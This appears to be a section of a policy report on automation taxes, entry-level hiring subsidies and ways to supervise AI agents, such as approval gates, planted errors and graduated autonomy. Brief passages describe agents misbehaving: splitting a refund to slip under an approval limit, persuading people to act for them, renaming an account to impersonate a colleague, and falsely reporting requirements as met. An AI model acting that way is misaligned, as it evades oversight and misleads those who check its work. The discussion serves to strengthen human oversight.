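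**Taxes on automation.** Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that American taxes encourage firms to automate too much. They estimate an effective tax rate of 25.5% to 33.5% on labour, compared with about 5% on equipment and software after the 2017 tax reform. A firm may therefore replace a worker with software that is no more productive, because the government taxes the software less. Cutting taxes on employment would reduce this bias without requiring anyone to define automation.

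A special tax on automation could go further by making a firm bear the full loss in sales that it causes. In the example based on Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, replacing one $100 worker saves a firm $70 but costs the industry $35 in sales, of which the firm bears $3.50. A tax of $31.50 would make it bear the rest. The firm would still automate this job, because it would come out $35 ahead, but it would keep workers whose replacement saved less than $35. The tax would therefore discourage so-so automation, which saves little, more than automation that saves a lot.

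Such a tax is difficult to design. A tax on all AI spending would also fall on an accountant who uses AI to work faster and keeps the job. A tax only on unsupervised AI would give firms a reason to hire one person to click "approve", which would reduce their tax without improving oversight. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles conclude in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that a robot tax makes sense only while the workers who can't change occupation are still in the labour force. That reasoning supports a temporary tax to slow sudden displacement.

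**Entry-level posts.** Governments can also make beginners cheaper to employ. Sweden cut the payroll tax on young workers from 31% to about 15% of their pay, which reduced the cost of employing them by roughly 12%. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) found that this raised young people's employment rate by two to three percentage points. Firms received the subsidy when they hired, the stage at which the American payroll data suggest young people are losing out.

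A 12% discount would not save a job that consists only of work an agent does for a tenth of the price. It might save one in which the beginner also deals with clients, or which the firm values partly as training. A government that wants to protect later oversight could make the subsidy conditional on training, for example by requiring trainee lawyers to draft some documents without AI and discuss their mistakes with a senior colleague. Without such a condition, firms might use the subsidy for jobs that only involve approving an agent's drafts, which would do little for later oversight.

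## Product design and workplace practices for supervision

Developers and employers can improve supervision without waiting for a law. Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that oversight degrades the overseer, list more than 20 possible measures. They did not test these measures, and much of the supporting research concerns attention in other jobs or people using AI advice, not people supervising agents. The table covers seven of the main measures.

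| Measure | What it should do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Stops the AI's answer from shaping the reviewer's | Tested on short decisions, with mixed results |
| Gating consequential actions | Saves attention for errors that would do serious harm | Common in products, but little evidence on how many errors it stops |
| Reviewing in batches | Reveals patterns that single requests hide | Proposed |
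| Planting known errors | Measures how many errors reviewers catch | Standard in experiments, proposed for supervising agents |
| Rotation and breaks | Limit fatigue | Older research on attention, no direct test with agents |
| Regular unaided practice | Preserves the skill that checking requires | Indirect and mixed |
| Separating the reviewer from those who gain by approval | Removes a reason to approve bad work | Proposed |

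### Choosing what people check

Gating means an agent must get explicit approval before a consequential step. The refund shop could let its agent pay anything under $200 and send larger refunds to a clerk, who would then have time to open each file. The agent might get round the limit by splitting a $1,000 refund into six payments, so the shop would have to apply the limit to each customer's total. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, warns that an agent allowed to send emails could persuade a person to do something the agent isn't allowed to do itself.

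An approval gate just before payment can also come too late to reveal the original mistake. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, errors typically occurred early. Returning the agent to its earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The clerk approving the payment therefore needs to see the receipt and the order date, not just the agent's conclusion that the refund is due.

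In batch review, the agent completes a unit of work and a person then reviews it all at once. A clerk who sees 40 refunds side by side may notice that one customer has claimed three times. But the shop has to hold the payments until the review, and a tired clerk can approve a whole batch with one click.

### Keeping reviewers fit for the job

Breaks and rotation have a sound basis in the older finding that people can watch an uneventful display attentively for only about half an hour. They work even if reviewers don't notice their own fatigue. But each handover loses some situation awareness, because the next person has to work out what the agent has been doing. Rotation also requires more than one person, so a shop with a single clerk can't use it.

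Rotation can include unaided practice, with clerks handling refunds by hand for part of each week. This should help them recognise errors, but nobody knows how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors whose detection rate fell after their hospitals introduced AI were still doing many colonoscopies without it, so if AI caused the fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

Employers can also train reviewers to expect errors. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report three experiments in a medical context in which warnings led people to adopt less of an AI's bias. This is more encouraging than the 2010 review's conclusion that instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but the two are compatible because a warning can reduce a bias without eliminating it.

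Having someone other than the user approve an agent's actions addresses the reviewer's motives rather than their attention. A sales manager whose bonus depends on closing deals is a poor choice to approve an agent's discounts. But an independent reviewer may not know what the user wanted. The person who asked a coding agent for a feature is often the only one who can tell whether the result is right, and is also the most eager to finish.

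### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* designs make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

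In one forcing design, people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their choice. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI. The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient.

| Result | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
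|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people who used the AI still did much worse on these questions than people without it. Results did not differ significantly between the three forcing designs, so the experiment does not show that recording a judgement first is better than a simple delay.

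Forcing also failed to improve overall accuracy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing makes people reject some correct advice too. The averages in the table imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, compared with a gain of about 19 percentage points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, forcing would reduce total accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

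This threshold is rough because the five-point loss is imprecise, but it is a good reason not to impose forcing on every action of an agent that is right 98% of the time. It makes more sense to add friction, such as an extra click or a disclaimer, at critical decision points, an option Ibrahim and colleagues describe.

The evidence that people dislike forcing designs is a little weaker than the experiment's summary suggests. Participants rated these designs significantly more complex, but the difference in how much they wanted to use them was small and could be due to chance. However, the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. One plausible reason is that people dislike effort. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental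 effort across a wide range of tasks.

Later tests have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people found shortest paths through a network or corrected short texts. Showing them part of the AI's explanation, so that they had to work out the rest, reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but a full explanation reduced it more.

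*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to supervising an agent. In it, 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before judging the draft, some identified the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

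People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than people who considered "what if" changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than doing no exercise. They nonetheless conclude that looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Participants rated the "what if" questions more helpful, although that group accepted the most faulty drafts, so user satisfaction is evidently a poor guide to which design works.

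### How to show people an agent's work

A reviewer can check an agent's work only through some display of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such displays, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent in these studies used a web browser to answer questions and carry out small tasks.

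In the first study, people used an existing display that listed the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find a child's ticket price and guessed it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a summary that linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

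| Display | Wrong answers spotted | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because a mistake in one step can be easy to miss when the overall sequence looks sensible. But each display came with different questions, so differences in question difficulty could explain some of the gap between displays.

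The final study added the specification to the full list of steps and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. People judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The reported averages imply that people spotted 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones.

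People who spotted an error took about 230 seconds with the new display, instead of 271. However, those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. One possible reason is that the display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported as met, even when it wasn't. A tick based on an independent check, such as a match with the sales record, would be more useful than one based on the agent's report.

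The study had only 12 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. It still suggests that employers should not assume oversight has improved just because reviewers work faster and feel surer of their decisions.

### Planting errors to measure detection

Planted errors, which a regulator might require as a test, can also help a firm estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Suppose the refund shop secretly adds 50 wrong refunds to the 1,000 that a clerk reviews, and makes sure none of the 50 is paid. If the clerk catches 30 of them, the estimated detection rate is 60%.

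The clerk also catches 12 real errors. If those 12 are 60% of the real errors, then there were about

12 / 0.6 = 20

real errors, and the clerk missed about eight. Without the planted errors, the shop would have known only about the 12.

If the clerk caught 60% of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 46% to 72%. The clerk might also have been lucky or unlucky with the real errors. Allowing for both, the clerk could plausibly have missed from about two to 20 real errors. Planting 200 errors would narrow the range for the detection rate to about seven percentage points either side, but chance would still affect how many of the small number of real errors the clerk caught.

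More seriously, the calculation assumes planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones. If the clerk catches only 30% of real errors, the 12 caught imply 40 in total and 28 missed. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggest that an audit with obvious errors could be badly misleading. The shop could plant copies of real mistakes that customers reported later, although these would still leave out errors that nobody noticed.

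Planting errors may also make the clerk more attentive, because there are now 70 errors among 1,050 refunds instead of 20 among 1,000. That would improve supervision during the audit, but the results would overstate how good supervision is at other times. A permanent programme with a few planted errors each day would avoid this problem.

Such a programme could also solve the payment problem described earlier, in which the bonus for checking must grow without limit as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose one refund in 20 contains a planted error, and checking a refund takes effort that the clerk values at 50 cents. If the clerk catches 60% of the planted errors, a $20 bonus for each one caught earns the clerk an average of 60 cents per check. Checking is then worthwhile however accurate the agent is, provided the clerk can't tell which errors are planted.

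Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when workers miss planted errors, employers give them a break, a different task or retraining. They also suggest testing the agent, for instance by asking it to summarise a deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't.

### Graduated autonomy

A record of detected errors can help a firm decide when an agent needs less approval. Under *graduated autonomy*, the firm decides how much approval each action needs based on its risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxes these requirements only as the agent proves reliable. OpenAI recommends a simple version of this, in which a company supervises sensitive actions until it is confident in its agent.

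In the refund shop, a clerk might at first approve each refund before the agent paid it. Once the agent had a good record, it could pay small refunds itself while the clerk checked a random sample. Later the clerk might review medium-sized refunds in an evening batch and approve only the largest ones beforehand. The shop would continue to require approval for much longer for anything it could not reverse, such as a transfer abroad.

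It is hard to decide how good an agent's record must be to justify giving it more freedom. If an agent makes no errors in 300 refunds, the shop can be about 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 1%. The shop would need about 3,000 refunds without an error to be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%. These figures assume that reviewers catch every error. If they catch 60%, 300 refunds with no detected errors show only that the rate is below about 1.7%. A firm that doesn't measure its reviewers' detection rate could therefore give an agent more freedom because the reviewers are careless.

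A good record is also evidence only about the kind of work the agent has done. An agent that handles $20 refunds perfectly may fail on $2,000 refunds with complicated histories, and a new model may make different mistakes. The firm should be ready to require approval again after an update or a run of errors. It also needs to keep checking a sample of the agent's work after it relaxes approval, to find out whether the agent has got worse.

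Graduated autonomy is a sensible way to reduce overreliance, but it does not protect jobs. As the agent improves, the scheme cuts the shop's approval work from about 17 hours a day towards two.

### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure what the user wants. Shavit and colleagues imagine someone who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and discovers too late that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan, a mistake that one question would have prevented. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues liked such questions, and some wanted more of them, preferably all at once. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where the aquarium is. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one of them because the agent had asked.

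An agent that asks too many questions brings back approval fatigue, and its questions can require users to disclose private information. A question is worth asking when the answer would probably change what the agent does and a mistake would be worse than the interruption. The agent could list its less important assumptions beside the result, where the user can correct them.

This measure depends on the agent recognising that something is wrong. In 31% of the failed runs studied by Wang and colleagues, a deviation was flagged but never corrected. In another case they describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

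A time limit would have stopped that agent even though it had not detected that it was stuck. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents pause periodically until a person reviews their work and authorises them to continue. Questions from the agent are therefore useful alongside time limits and approval gates, but are a poor substitute for them.

### Delay, surveillance, gaming and competition

A 30-second wait before each of the shop's 1,000 refunds would take more than eight hours of staff time a day if clerks did nothing else while waiting. For actions that can be undone, Shavit and colleagues propose a log that users can review afterwards, which lets them see some of what the agent did without delaying it.

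Measuring supervision requires monitoring the people who do it. Besides planting errors, employers could track how quickly staff approve requests, how often they overrule the agent, and whether they look for more evidence when the stakes are high. Mitchell and colleagues present the last measure as a new proposal. Their warning about workplace surveillance applies to all of these measures. Reporting results by team would protect individuals better, but would make it harder to spot someone who needs a break.

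Speed and overrides are also easy to game. If managers require two minutes per file, clerks can open it and wait. If they reward overrides, clerks can reject correct refunds. Planted errors are harder to game because a clerk has to find them, but staff may learn to recognise their style or warn one another. The shop would need to vary the errors and count how many correct refunds each team rejects.

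Competition pushes firms to remove these measures. Having a second AI of the same size check everything the first one writes could double computing costs, and Shavit and colleagues warn that companies may cut monitoring to undercut each other on price. Developers face similar pressure to interrupt users less. A shop choosing between two agents can easily see which is cheaper and which interrupts its clerks less, but it would have to plant errors in both to learn which setup lets more bad refunds through.
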